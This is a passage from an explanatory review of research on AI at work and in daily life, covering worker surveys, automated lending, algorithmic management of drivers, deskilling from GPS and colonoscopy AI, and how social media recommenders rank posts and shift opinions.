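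The finding about creativity depends on the simulated workers, since it did not reappear when the researchers used only the human ratings. The other six differences did, so the results for freedom and happiness are more secure. However, the human sample was small, and the researchers chose its tasks partly because AI was likely to affect them.

Ranjit and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o's ratings agreed with people's. On a five-point scale, its ratings differed from a person's by 1.1 points on average, only slightly more than people's ratings differed from one another. Adding GPT-4o as an extra rater increased a standard measure of agreement by 0.108. But when the researchers shuffled its ratings among the tasks, agreement still rose by 0.079, so only about a quarter of the improvement depended on matching GPT-4o's ratings to the right tasks.

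The differences between tasks were also small, since the researchers counted any difference above a tenth of a point. A task counts as exposed if AI could substantially speed it up, even if a person still does it. The ratings describe how people feel about their tasks now. An art director who gets five rough layouts from AI in a minute might enjoy choosing among them or miss drawing the first one.

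Ranjit and colleagues also asked 197 developers what character an AI system should have for the same tasks, and found a mismatch between what developers intend to build and what workers want. Developers favoured polite, strict and imaginative systems, while workers wanted straightforward, tolerant and practical ones. In the simulated ratings, the disagreement over strictness was widest in social services and education, where people often need to make exceptions. For example, a teacher may have a good reason to accept a late essay that a strict program would penalise. Both groups wanted systems that were open to challenge. Most of the developers worked in software, data or IT and used AI every week, but they don't necessarily decide how strict an employer's software is.

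Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, used the same workers and tasks to study what people want to hand over to AI. They measured how pointless each task felt with five statements based on the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs", which even the people who do them consider worthless. When a task felt one standard deviation more pointless, workers' wish for AI to do all of it was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale. Workers also thought AI would need less help from them on more pointless tasks.

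This suggests a sensible division of labour, but an employer would need to ask its own staff to work it out, because job descriptions wouldn't show it. Ghia and colleagues' model held the task constant, so the estimate mainly reflects people who disagreed about the same task. Each person also gave both answers in the same sitting, and someone who is fed up with her job may call everything pointless and want to hand all of it over. A task can also matter without feeling meaningful. One nurse found recording vital signs less meaningful than interpreting tests, but the nurse on the next shift needs those records.

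Removing the easy tasks can make a job more tiring. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, describe research by Waardenburg at an organisation that automated simple customer-service requests. The staff found more meaning in the emotional support they now had time to give. But the simple requests had given them a rest, and the work that remained felt psychologically heavy. If a survey had asked those employees beforehand which tasks they found dull, their answers might well have supported automating the simple requests.

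Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed 24 people in IT, hospitality and healthcare about a future with AI. IT and healthcare workers expected better hours but lower social status, because others would wrongly assume that AI did most of their work. Waiters, cooks and other service workers expected no improvement in their hours but thought that working with AI would raise their status. Few of the service workers had much experience of AI, so these are guesses. Still, the interviews suggest that an average across occupations could combine gains in one with losses in another, even on a single measure such as status.

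### What a job is worth besides the pay

If AI takes someone's job, replacing the salary may not make up for everything they lose. The polling organisation More in Common surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India for *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026). Of the respondents, 81% said they were satisfied with their jobs. A third mainly valued the work itself, for example because it gave them a sense of purpose. Another 26% mainly valued the pay and benefits, 23% the company of others and 17% the status.

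Workers then considered a hypothetical guaranteed income that they would receive if they left their jobs. Most said they would leave if it matched their current salary, but 20% said they would stay even if it were 120% of that salary. That share was nearly the same among low earners (21%) and high earners (22%), which suggests that well-paid professionals are not the only workers who care about their work.

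The strength of this attachment is less clear. People who valued the work itself typically wanted 80% of their salary in return for leaving their job, compared with 70% for people who worked for the pay. After Jacobs allowed for income, occupation, country and other differences, the average gap shrank to about two percentage points, or five to six when accounting for people who refused every offer. Jacobs concludes that a basic income might be necessary after a wave of automation but could still fail to compensate people. That seems right for the fifth who refused every offer, but most of the others put a limited price on their work, at least in a survey where nobody had to quit. Jacobs works partly at Google DeepMind, an AI developer, which also supported the survey.

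People might also lose some of the value of a job while they still have it. In *Replaceable but Employed*, a model for the National Bureau of Economic Research, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) assumes that workers value both producing something useful and the difference their own performance makes. Under that assumption, a machine that can do the task reduces the second source of meaning but not the first, even if nobody ever uses the machine.

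Suppose a museum pays Irena 2,500 euros a month to translate its labels. She would want 2,800 for the same work if it made no difference who did it, so knowing that visitors depend on her is worth 300 euros to her. Then a company shows that its software could translate the labels almost as well. They are as useful as ever, but visitors no longer depend on her in the same way, and this part of the job is now worth only 100 euros. What happens next depends on her wage:

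- If wages can adjust, the museum must now pay 2,700 euros to fill the job. Suppose the software costs 2,650 euros a month to run. It could not compete with Irena at her old wage, but it can now replace her.
- If a contract fixes her pay, Irena bears the loss herself, up to the point where she would be better off in another job.

When wages adjust, the company can charge the museum up to 2,700 euros a month, because a human translator now costs that much. The company then earns up to 50 euros a month, while the museum pays 200 euros a month more than before for its labels. Irena moves to another job that is about as good for her. The invention is profitable, but the company, the museum and Irena together are 150 euros a month worse off. The numbers are illustrative, but the steps are those of Gans's argument.

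Gans's argument implies that developers have an extra reason to target meaningful jobs. These jobs often pay less because the work is part of the reward, so a machine that removes this reward raises the cost of employing people. Gans also distinguishes a machine's quality, which improves the output, from its publicity, which only weakens the appeal of human work. A company could therefore profit from demonstrating its machine in public before it has any customers.

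A model like this shows what follows if people value being needed, but not how many people do or how much. The Finnish survey offers some indirect evidence. Employees who thought technology might soon replace their work were less satisfied with their jobs, whether or not their workplace used AI. However, they may have worried about their income rather than the meaning of their work, and dissatisfied people may also feel more replaceable. The share who saw such a threat was about 8% in both 2018 and 2023, so early publicity about chatbots had not made Finns in general feel replaceable. The share was 15.5% among those who used AI themselves.

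*When AI Does the Work*, by Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, comes closer to testing Gans's idea with the experiment described earlier on slogans labelled as AI's work. But the participants believed that AI had already done part of the work, while Gans's idea requires only that people know it could. Chess gives a reason to doubt the idea, since people still devote their lives to the game decades after computers began beating the best players. But chess may differ from Irena's work, because players perhaps care about beating each other, while she cares about whether the museum's visitors can read the labels.

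### Loan consultants without an override

*What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?* (Strich, Mayer and Fiedler, 2021) examines a loan company whose AI system made the lending decisions. Consultants still dealt with customers, but they could not influence, adapt or overrule its decisions. In more than 60 interviews, mostly with consultants, the researchers asked how people saw their role after losing its central part. One consultant quoted by the University of Passau remembered being able to decide on a million euros alone.

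The consultants could not change the system's decision, but some influenced it by altering the information the system used. For instance, a consultant who knew that an applicant was about to be promoted might enter next year's salary instead of this year's.

This let the consultants influence decisions without the authority to do so. In terms of meaningful human control, the workaround might help the company track a relevant reason, because a coming promotion matters and the form may have no box for it. But it damages tracing, because the records show a decision by the system based on a false salary, and nobody reading them could tell that a consultant had in effect approved the loan. A consultant could also use the same trick to help a friend or meet a sales target. An official way to add information and request a second look would have let the company consider relevant reasons and keep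 an accurate record.

The case also helps to explain an odd result in Ghia and colleagues' survey, where "Process loan applications" was one of the tasks that workers found pointless. That phrase could describe a consultant who interviews a customer, weighs the risk and decides on the loan, or one who only types in the customer's details and reads out the answer, as this company's consultants did after it automated the decision.

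### Drivers steered by an app

Ride-hailing companies manage hundreds of thousands of drivers mostly through an app. This is called algorithmic management, and much of it takes the form of suggestions. In *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (2016), Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark studied Uber drivers' online forums and interviewed seven drivers. The app showed drivers maps of areas with high demand and high fares. It also offered them rides without revealing the destination, and drivers who declined too many could lose access to the app.

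The journalist Noam Scheiber described more of these methods in the *New York Times* in 2017. Drivers who tried to log off got an earnings reminder like the one Ruehle criticises. The app also offered the next ride before the current one ended, so drivers had no natural moment to stop.

A driver can ignore any one of these prompts, but critics of algorithmic nudging argue that the prompts should be judged together, and that calling them nudges makes instructions look optional. The company that sends them also sets the fares, decides what drivers can see and controls who may keep working. *Algorithms at Work* (2020), a research review by Katherine Kellogg, Melissa Valentine and Angèle Christin, therefore treats recommendations and rewards as methods of managerial control, alongside rating workers and replacing them.

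The criticism is fair when a driver would lose out by refusing an offer or can't judge whether it's worth taking. If she follows the map across town and the high fares have gone when she arrives, she pays for the petrol. She is also responsible for a decision that the company influenced with information it didn't share. The criticism is weaker when the map is accurate and drivers can ignore it without penalty, because knowing where customers are helps them earn more in less time.

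Many ride-hailing drivers don't feel controlled. Lindsey Cameron followed the industry for seven years for *The Making of the "Good Bad" Job* (2024) and found that the app constantly gave drivers small choices, such as whether to take a ride or when to go online. Some drivers generally followed the prompts, while others manipulated what they told the system, rather like the loan consultants. Both groups came to see themselves as skilled and in charge of their work, and their effort served the company.

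Cameron's drivers were making real choices, but only among options that the company set and could change overnight. A questionnaire about felt autonomy would not measure that control. The drivers' satisfaction still matters, because many could compare the app with a human boss they had liked less.

The European Union's rules for platform work give people a right to human review of some automated decisions. That right may help a driver whose account the company closes, but it is less useful when a message prompts her to keep driving for another hour, because there may be no decision to review. Ranjit and colleagues mention remedies that fit this case better, such as collective bargaining over the software and giving workers' representatives access to information about how it allocates and evaluates work. The representatives could then find out, for instance, whether the app sends its earnings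 reminders mostly to tired drivers.

### Advice, orders and unofficial discretion

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* uses records from a small-business lender where an AI system only recommends and loan officers make the decisions. The officers added more profit beyond the recommendations when a decision relied more on soft information, which is hard to enter on a form, such as an impression of the owner's character. They added less when their own interests diverged from the company's or they had trouble taking in all the information.

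Judging the company's officers on both the number and the quality of the loans they approved made their soft information more valuable and reduced the harm from self-interest, but it increased the harm from their mental limits. The right to depart from a recommendation therefore improves lending only under some conditions. In a case study, the Berlin research institute HIIG examined credit decisions in which front-desk staff, risk analysts and outside agencies worked with automated models. It concluded that human judgement is indispensable in lending, particularly in ambiguous cases.

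The consultants in Strich and colleagues' study probably had soft information too, but no legitimate way to use it. The main practical difference between the two arrangements is that an officer whose software only advises her can disagree openly, and her employer can later check whether she was right. If the software decides, staff can act on a disagreement only by entering false figures, and nobody can learn from it. The system's decisions may also get worse if its makers later train it on those figures.

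The line between advice and orders is less clear in daily work. For the hurried insurance claims handler, advice is in effect an order, while the loan consultants had no override but still changed some decisions. A researcher who looked only at the software would misjudge how much discretion people had in both cases. To judge it correctly, the researcher needs to know how long it takes to disagree, what happens to people who do, and whether anyone records their reasons.

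Surveys can measure some of this. *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* describes a German survey of more than 8,000 employees, which specifically covered technology that gives workers instructions. But the people who write a questionnaire have to know what to ask, and few would have thought to ask loan consultants whether they falsified salaries. Consultants would also be reluctant to admit it on a form their employer might see. The interviewers could win their trust and follow up on unexpected answers.

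One case is also enough to refute a general claim. The loan consultants couldn't overrule the system, but they still influenced its decisions by entering false figures. The interviews can't show how common this practice is, though, and drivers who post on forums may be angrier than those who don't. Researchers could now survey loan staff anonymously at many companies, asking how often they enter figures they know to be false and whether they have any other way to object.

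## Observational studies of the skills people hand over

A loan consultant who can no longer approve loans may still know how to judge one. After years without practice, she may lose that ability too, and giving her back the final say would not restore it. Most of the evidence on this kind of loss comes from GPS navigation, because millions of people have used it for years and researchers can take it away for an hour to see how well people manage without it.

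### Drivers and their mental maps

People navigate in two main ways. They can build a mental map of how landmarks are positioned relative to one another, which depends heavily on the brain's hippocampus. Or they can learn a series of responses, such as turning left at the petrol station, which takes less attention but can fail when they approach from another direction. Following GPS directions resembles the second method. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested whether heavy GPS users also favour the second method when they have no device.

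The researchers recruited 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week, and used interviews to estimate each person's lifetime hours of GPS use. The drivers explored two virtual mazes. In one, twelve paths led away from a central platform, with pyramids, trees and mountains in the distance. Drivers saw the paths two at a time and learned which path in each pair led to an object. Then the researchers paired the paths differently. Someone who had learned "go left at the pyramids" would now tend to choose the wrong path, while someone who had learned that the object lay just to the right of the pyramids would still find it.

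Drivers with more GPS experience did slightly worse on their first attempt at the new pairs (a correlation of −0.22). In the other maze, they noticed fewer landmarks (−0.26) and drew poorer maps (−0.22). GPS experience accounts for only 5% to 7% of the variation in these scores. It was not clearly linked to how quickly people learned either maze.

Three years later the researchers invited everyone back, which they had not originally planned to do, and only 13 people came. Those who had used GPS more since the first tests tended to decline more in drawing the map (correlation −0.52) and in their second attempt at the new pairs (−0.68). With so few people, the true value of the second correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.10 to −0.91. Dahmani and Bohbot calculated 22 correlations for the follow-up, and seven were statistically significant, all in the direction they expected. Chance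 alone would usually produce fewer, but the measures overlap, so one or two unusual drivers could have influenced several of the correlations.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Miola, Muffato and colleagues, *GPS use and navigation ability*, reviewed 23 studies and pooled the results of 18.

| What the studies measured | Pooled correlation with GPS use | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of an environment, such as drawing a map of it | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
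| Self-reported sense of direction | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 |
| Wayfinding, such as reaching a destination efficiently | +0.07 | −0.28 to +0.41 |

The wayfinding result is hard to interpret because people could use the GPS during the test in eight of the nine experiments. Those eight mostly measured how well people travel with the device, so they provide little evidence about how people would manage without it.

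Findings on environmental knowledge differ by type of study. All five studies that correlated people's GPS use with their knowledge found that those who used GPS more tended to know less. Another six compared people who navigated with GPS with people who used a map, a compass, other people's directions or no aid. In two of these the GPS users learned less, in two they did better on at least one measure, and in two there was no difference. Such experiments are better at identifying causes, but they cover a single outing. Someone who learns little about a route while following spoken directions may still be able to learn the next one without them. Miola and colleagues rated 16 of the 23 studies as having a moderate or high risk of bias.

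Two other studies found no relationship between GPS use and navigation ability. Yavuz, He and colleagues (2024), in *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation*, tested 822 Americans with a mobile game that predicts real-world wayfinding, and those who relied more on GPS did no worse. Stieger, Volsa and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Cognition in the Field*, recorded how much 217 Canadians and Australians used Google Maps over two weeks. Use was unrelated to their sense of direction, though two weeks of use may not reflect someone's habits over ten years. If GPS weakens general navigation ability, the effect is probably small for most people.

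### Which came first?

These correlations fit both explanations mentioned earlier, that GPS weakens the skill and that weak navigators use GPS more. Topete, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *How is GPS used?* that both could be true of the same person, who uses GPS because she lacks confidence and loses more confidence because she never practises.

Dahmani and Bohbot think it unlikely that poor navigation led their drivers to use GPS, because those with more GPS experience did not rate their own sense of direction any lower. This is weak evidence, since the ratings were a poor guide to performance. In the first maze, people who thought they had a good sense of direction learned faster but made more mistakes once the paths changed. In the second, the ratings did not correlate significantly with any score. A driver could have poor spatial memory, turn to GPS because she kept arriving late,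 and still think her sense of direction was fine.

Total hours of use also combine different habits. Topete and colleagues asked 249 young adults, most of them about 19 or 20, how often they used four functions of GPS. They used it most for time and traffic estimates, which replace no skill, because even a perfect mental map does not include current traffic. They used every function less in places they knew better. People with a better sense of direction used turn-by-turn directions less (−0.46), but the link with looking over a route before setting off was weaker and not statistically significant (−0.19).

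Topete and colleagues also had 61 of these people learn the layout of a virtual campus. Those who felt more dependent on GPS did worse (−0.34), but how often they used any particular function was not clearly related to their scores. Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024) found in *Development of a self-report measure of GPS uses* that people who used GPS to orient themselves did better on a map task. An app that shows the surrounding streets might help some users learn them.

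To separate the two explanations, researchers could test the navigation skills of several hundred people just before they start driving, log their use of turn-by-turn directions, and retest them every year. If GPS weakens the skill, heavy users should fall behind light users who started with the same score. If weak navigators choose GPS, low scores at the start should predict heavy use later. An experiment would also guard against outside causes, such as a new job. Researchers could ask a randomly chosen half of a group of regular users to study the route before each trip and drive without directions for a year, then test how well everyone finds their way around an unfamiliar town without their phones.

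### Remembering and checking what a search can find

Search engines may affect memory in a similar way. In 2011 Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner reported in *Google Effects on Memory* that people remember less of what they expect to be able to look up. In one experiment, people typed trivia into a computer. Those who believed the computer would erase the trivia recalled more of it than those who believed the computer would save it.

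The paper's replication record is mixed. In another of its experiments, people were slower to name the colour of computer-related words after difficult trivia questions, supposedly because the questions made them think of computers. In 2018 a team led by Colin Camerer repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and this was one of the eight that failed to replicate. But the experiment tested what comes to mind when people don't know an answer, so its failure doesn't refute the claim about forgetting. Schooler and Storm tested that claim in 2021 and found that people remembered saved information less well than deleted information if they thought the saving was reliable.

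This condition suggests that people sensibly save effort when they trust the record. The experiments also tested memory for particular facts, so they do not show that years of searching make people worse at memorising when they try.

People who rely on AI-written summaries hand over the reading as well as the search. The Pew Research Center followed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits and on a source cited in the summary in only 1%. Without a summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits. They were also more likely to end their browsing session on a page with a summary (26%) than on one without (16%).

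The summaries may not have caused the whole difference. Google shows them more for some kinds of search than others, and a person looking up the boiling point of ethanol has little reason to click on anything. But the 1% figure shows that people hardly ever checked a summary by opening the sources it cited. Finding out whether they gradually become worse at judging sources would require testing the same people over time.

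### Polish endoscopists on days without AI

Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They measure their performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems that mark suspicious growths on the screen raised the rate by about eight percentage points across 20 randomised trials.

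Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021. The 19 experienced endoscopists in the study had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on. The researchers excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the AI was introduced, when doctors were still getting used to it.

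The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). This is a drop of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of the original rate. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes at the same time, and there were many. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture, and the reason for the examination was missing from the records in 37% of the unaided cases. Busier doctors may also have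 hurried, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation. The largest drop, of 12 points, was at the centre that had started with the highest rate, where some decline would be likely by chance.

In the same three months, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, less than the 28.4% they had found unaided before it arrived. If the patients were similar throughout, the AI did not make up for the skill that the doctors had lost. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, the gap between 25.3% and the unaided 22.4% could be the ordinary benefit of AI, with no loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first interpretation and suggest that earlier trials may have overstated AI's benefits by comparing it with doctors whose skills it had already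 weakened. Their data can't rule out the second, particularly as the difference between 28.4% and 25.3% was not statistically significant after adjustment.

Even if the decline was real, these doctors probably still knew how to recognise an adenoma, because they had practised for decades and still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on the system made them less motivated and less focused when it was off. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while using AI. If the problem was attention, the doctors might recover much faster than if they had lost the skill.

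### A Norwegian trial after the AI was gone

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres, because Norway's national registry already records this.

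| Doctors and measure | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors: any adenoma | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, while still using AI on other days |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors: polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after AI was removed |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors: polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after AI was removed |

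The Norwegian doctors showed no significant loss of skill. AI helped the less experienced ones while they had it, but the apparent gain afterwards disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor had done each examination. Three of the seven, who had found fewer polyps than the group average from the start, did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase, which raised the group's overall rate. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegians had stopped.

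The two studies are compatible in other ways too. The Norwegian measure leaves out polyps smaller than five millimetres, so it would not show a decline in finding those. In Poland, the average number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) that doctors found hardly changed. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked using it; if so, they had little chance to become dependent on it. Finally, six doctors are too few to rule out a moderate loss. The confidence interval for this group allows for a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

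Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a study by Okumura's team in which unaided detection rates did not fall over three years after AI was introduced. However, doctors may improve with experience in that time, which could conceal any loss of skill from using AI. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work with and without AI in a random order. Such trials would better separate the effect of AI from that of time.

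### When a lost skill weakens control

Losing a skill weakens people's control over a machine if they still need that skill for their part of the job. An endoscopist who uses AI to detect growths has to supervise it and spot any that it fails to mark. If her ability declines, she is still responsible for the patient but less able to meet that responsibility. She would lose competence as well as accuracy, and become more prone to over-reliance. A decline like the Polish one would therefore matter even in a clinic that never turned its AI off.

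Someone who has to take over from a machine needs the skill at short notice, often in bad conditions. Dahmani and Bohbot mention the Inuit of northern Canada, who traditionally navigate by the wind, snowdrifts and stars. A traveller there who depends too heavily on GPS may die if it breaks down, whereas a driver in Montreal whose phone runs out of power can ask for directions at a shop. As machines become more reliable, such emergencies become rarer, but people also get less practice for them.

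People may also need a skill to judge whether a machine that works perfectly has the right goal. In the Arctic, the most direct route that a GPS finds is rarely the best one, because the device doesn't take the safety of the terrain into account. A traveller who can read the snow can see that the most direct route is the wrong goal. In endoscopy, critics say that the extra polyps found with AI are mostly tiny and very unlikely to become cancer, and it takes medical knowledge to decide whether finding more of them is an improvement.

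Losing other skills can do little harm, especially when mistakes are obvious, easy to correct and not dangerous, as most wrong turns are. For some people, handing over navigation may even increase their freedom. Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues (2025), in *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, surveyed and tested 895 drivers with an average age of 71. Those who used GPS more often had less confidence in their ability to orient themselves, but did no worse on tests of memory and orientation. GPS users drove about 6,900 miles a year, compared with 5,500 for the others, and GPS use was also associated with more driving among people who did poorly on an orientation test. People who drive further have more use for GPS, so it may not be the cause of the extra driving. But if GPS lets a nervous driver visit her sister instead of staying at home, she gains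 more control over her life than she loses by not learning the route.

The same tool can therefore be harmless for one person and risky for another. To find out which applies to its staff, an employer could regularly test them without the software and compare the results with those from before it was introduced. This would work for the Norwegian doctors, who had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began. A trainee who had used AI since her first examination would have no earlier results to compare, and might never have learned the skill at all.

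## Recommender systems in use: what they follow and whether users can steer them

An endoscopist can compare the AI's marks with the picture on her screen, but someone scrolling through a social media feed sees only the posts the software has picked and can't tell what it left out. Researchers have studied what recommender systems follow, and whether users can change it, by questioning people about their own feeds, altering the ranking with browser extensions and running automated accounts.

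### How a feed is made

Most large feeds work in roughly the same way:

1. The software gathers candidates, such as recent posts from accounts the user follows and popular posts from strangers.
2. For each post, it predicts how likely the user is to take each of several actions. Twitter's software predicted ten in April 2023, including replying, retweeting and lingering for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.
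3. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results to get a score.
4. It puts the posts with the highest scores at the top.
5. It records what the user does.
6. The company retrains the software on these records, so today's clicks affect tomorrow's feed.

The weights can matter as much as the predictions. Sam, from the earlier example, clicks on 10% of the documentaries that a video site shows him and 25% of the videos about celebrity quarrels. Suppose the site also asks some users whether they want more videos like the one they have just seen. It predicts that Sam would say yes to 80% of the documentaries and 20% of the quarrels. His score for each video is then:

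*score = click weight × P(click) + wish weight × P(says yes)*

| Video | P(click) | P(says yes) | Score with click weight 1, wish weight 0.1 | Score with click weight 0.1, wish weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrel | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.225 |
| Documentary | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.81 |

The predictions are the same in both cases, but the quarrel ranks first with one set of weights and the documentary ranks first with the other. With a click weight of 1, the videos tie at a wish weight of 0.25, and the documentary ranks first at any higher wish weight.

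Milli and colleagues say companies still rank mainly by engagement, which includes clicks, replies and viewing time, because sites have vast numbers of clicks to learn from but few survey answers. The last two steps can then reinforce the first result. Once quarrels fill the top of Sam's feed, the site learns a lot about which quarrels he clicks on but little about which documentaries he might have liked.

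A company can also add its own interests, such as a commission, to the score. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, measured people's preferences and then had them choose among options with personalised recommendations. When the algorithm served only the user's interests, people chose options with a higher expected value.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

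In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the top ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for each of 806 American users, and the ten newest tweets from the accounts each user followed. The users saw the two sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they said how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

Overall, users liked the algorithm's picks slightly more than the newest tweets (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its political picks less than the political tweets among the newest (by 0.18). The algorithm's political picks also expressed much more anger (by 0.75), and its picks left users feeling worse about their political opponents (by 0.17).

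Twitter's tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. For political tweets, then, time spent was a poor guide to what people said they wanted. The evidence on tweets in general is more favorable to the algorithm, and it doesn't support the broad claim that ranking by engagement gives people a feed they dislike. However, a chronological feed is a weak comparison because its tweets aren't selected for quality.

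Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences, using the ten tweets each user had rated highest out of about 20. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A platform that followed people's stated wishes might respect their autonomy more and still do little to improve political debate. Users might have picked more civil tweets from their opponents if the pool had been larger, since about half the tweets in this one had been selected for engagement.

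Stated wishes also reflect more than personal taste. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied young adults and concluded that people who curate a feed judge what should be visible and appropriate in a shared space. Someone may ask for more foreign news because she thinks people ought to see it, but not read it herself.

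### Feeds that researchers reranked

In the largest recent experiment, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election. A control group kept the platforms' own ranking, and everyone else got one of five alternatives at random. One alternative moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up and insults and outrage down. Another added news from 95 credible sources with a range of political views.

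| Outcome, all five alternatives together | Difference from the platforms' own ranking |
|---|---|
| Gap between feelings towards own party and the other party | 1.5 points smaller on a 100-point scale |
| Active time per day | 0.37 minutes less on Facebook, 0.2 less on Reddit, 0.32 more on X |
| Index of good experiences on the platforms | 0.038 standard deviations lower |
| Wellbeing, news knowledge, empathy with the other side, support for partisan violence | No significant effect |

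Even the group that received extra news did not know significantly more about the news. That group and the group that saw posts challenging political stereotypes reported the largest declines in their experience of the platforms.

Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform could reduce hostility between parties without losing much business, and the small changes in time spent support this. But the benefit was also small, and only three of the ten main outcomes changed significantly. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants' phones still showed them the usual feeds. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, people might also write different posts, which could make the effect larger.

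An earlier test on X gave similar results. Piccardi and colleagues, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), showed some people fewer hostile political posts. Those people felt less angry and less sad while they used the feed, but the survey afterwards did not show this difference. They visited X about as often as before.

In these experiments the researchers set the goal, and Stray's participants did not know which ranking they had. The results show that engagement is not the only workable target, but not that users gain control when somebody replaces it. A feed that makes people warmer towards their opponents but that they enjoy a little less may serve an admirable goal, but it still reflects someone else's idea of a good feed.

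### Does a feed change tastes or reveal them?

Sam's viewing records can't show whether the site has changed what he likes. Suppose he always clicks on 25% of the videos of quarrels he is shown and 10% of the documentaries. In January the site shows him 20 quarrels and 80 documentaries. He clicks on five quarrels and eight documentaries, so quarrels make up 38% of his clicks. In June it shows him 80 quarrels and 20 documentaries. He clicks on 20 quarrels and two documentaries, so quarrels make up 91% of his clicks, although his tastes haven't changed.

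If Sam went from clicking on 25% of the quarrels he sees to clicking on 35%, it could mean that he had developed a taste for quarrels or that the software had got better at finding the kind he always liked. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to assign people to different feeds at random and measure their views outside the feed.

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to use either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Because they had asked which feed each participant used before, they could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

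| Share of participants who | Stayed chronological → switched the algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic → switched the algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% → 82.1% | 80.5% → 78.9% |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% → 25.2% | 23.4% → 22.4% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% → 11.7% | 9.8% → 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events towards conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations, but switching it off had no comparable effect. Neither change affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party.

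Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users posts by conservative activists, and some users followed those activists and kept following them after switching the algorithm off. A chronological feed can therefore still reflect the algorithm's earlier influence. This may also explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which switched the algorithm off during the 2020 election, found no effect on political attitudes. It also makes the Twitter survey harder to interpret, because the algorithm had probably influenced whom those users followed.

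This is good evidence that a recommender can change opinions as well as reveal them. It is weaker evidence about lasting values, because the opinions that changed were about current news. The people who switched the algorithm on had also been using a feed that was not X's default, so they may differ from most users. Demand also explains part of what people watch. Later studies discussed by Milli and colleagues found that viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links on other sites, although researchers had once suspected YouTube's recommendations of leading them there.

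A survey of individual attitudes could miss effects that appear only in the network as a whole. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) found that a chronological feed made a political debate less segregated, because users spread their attention more evenly over the accounts they already followed.

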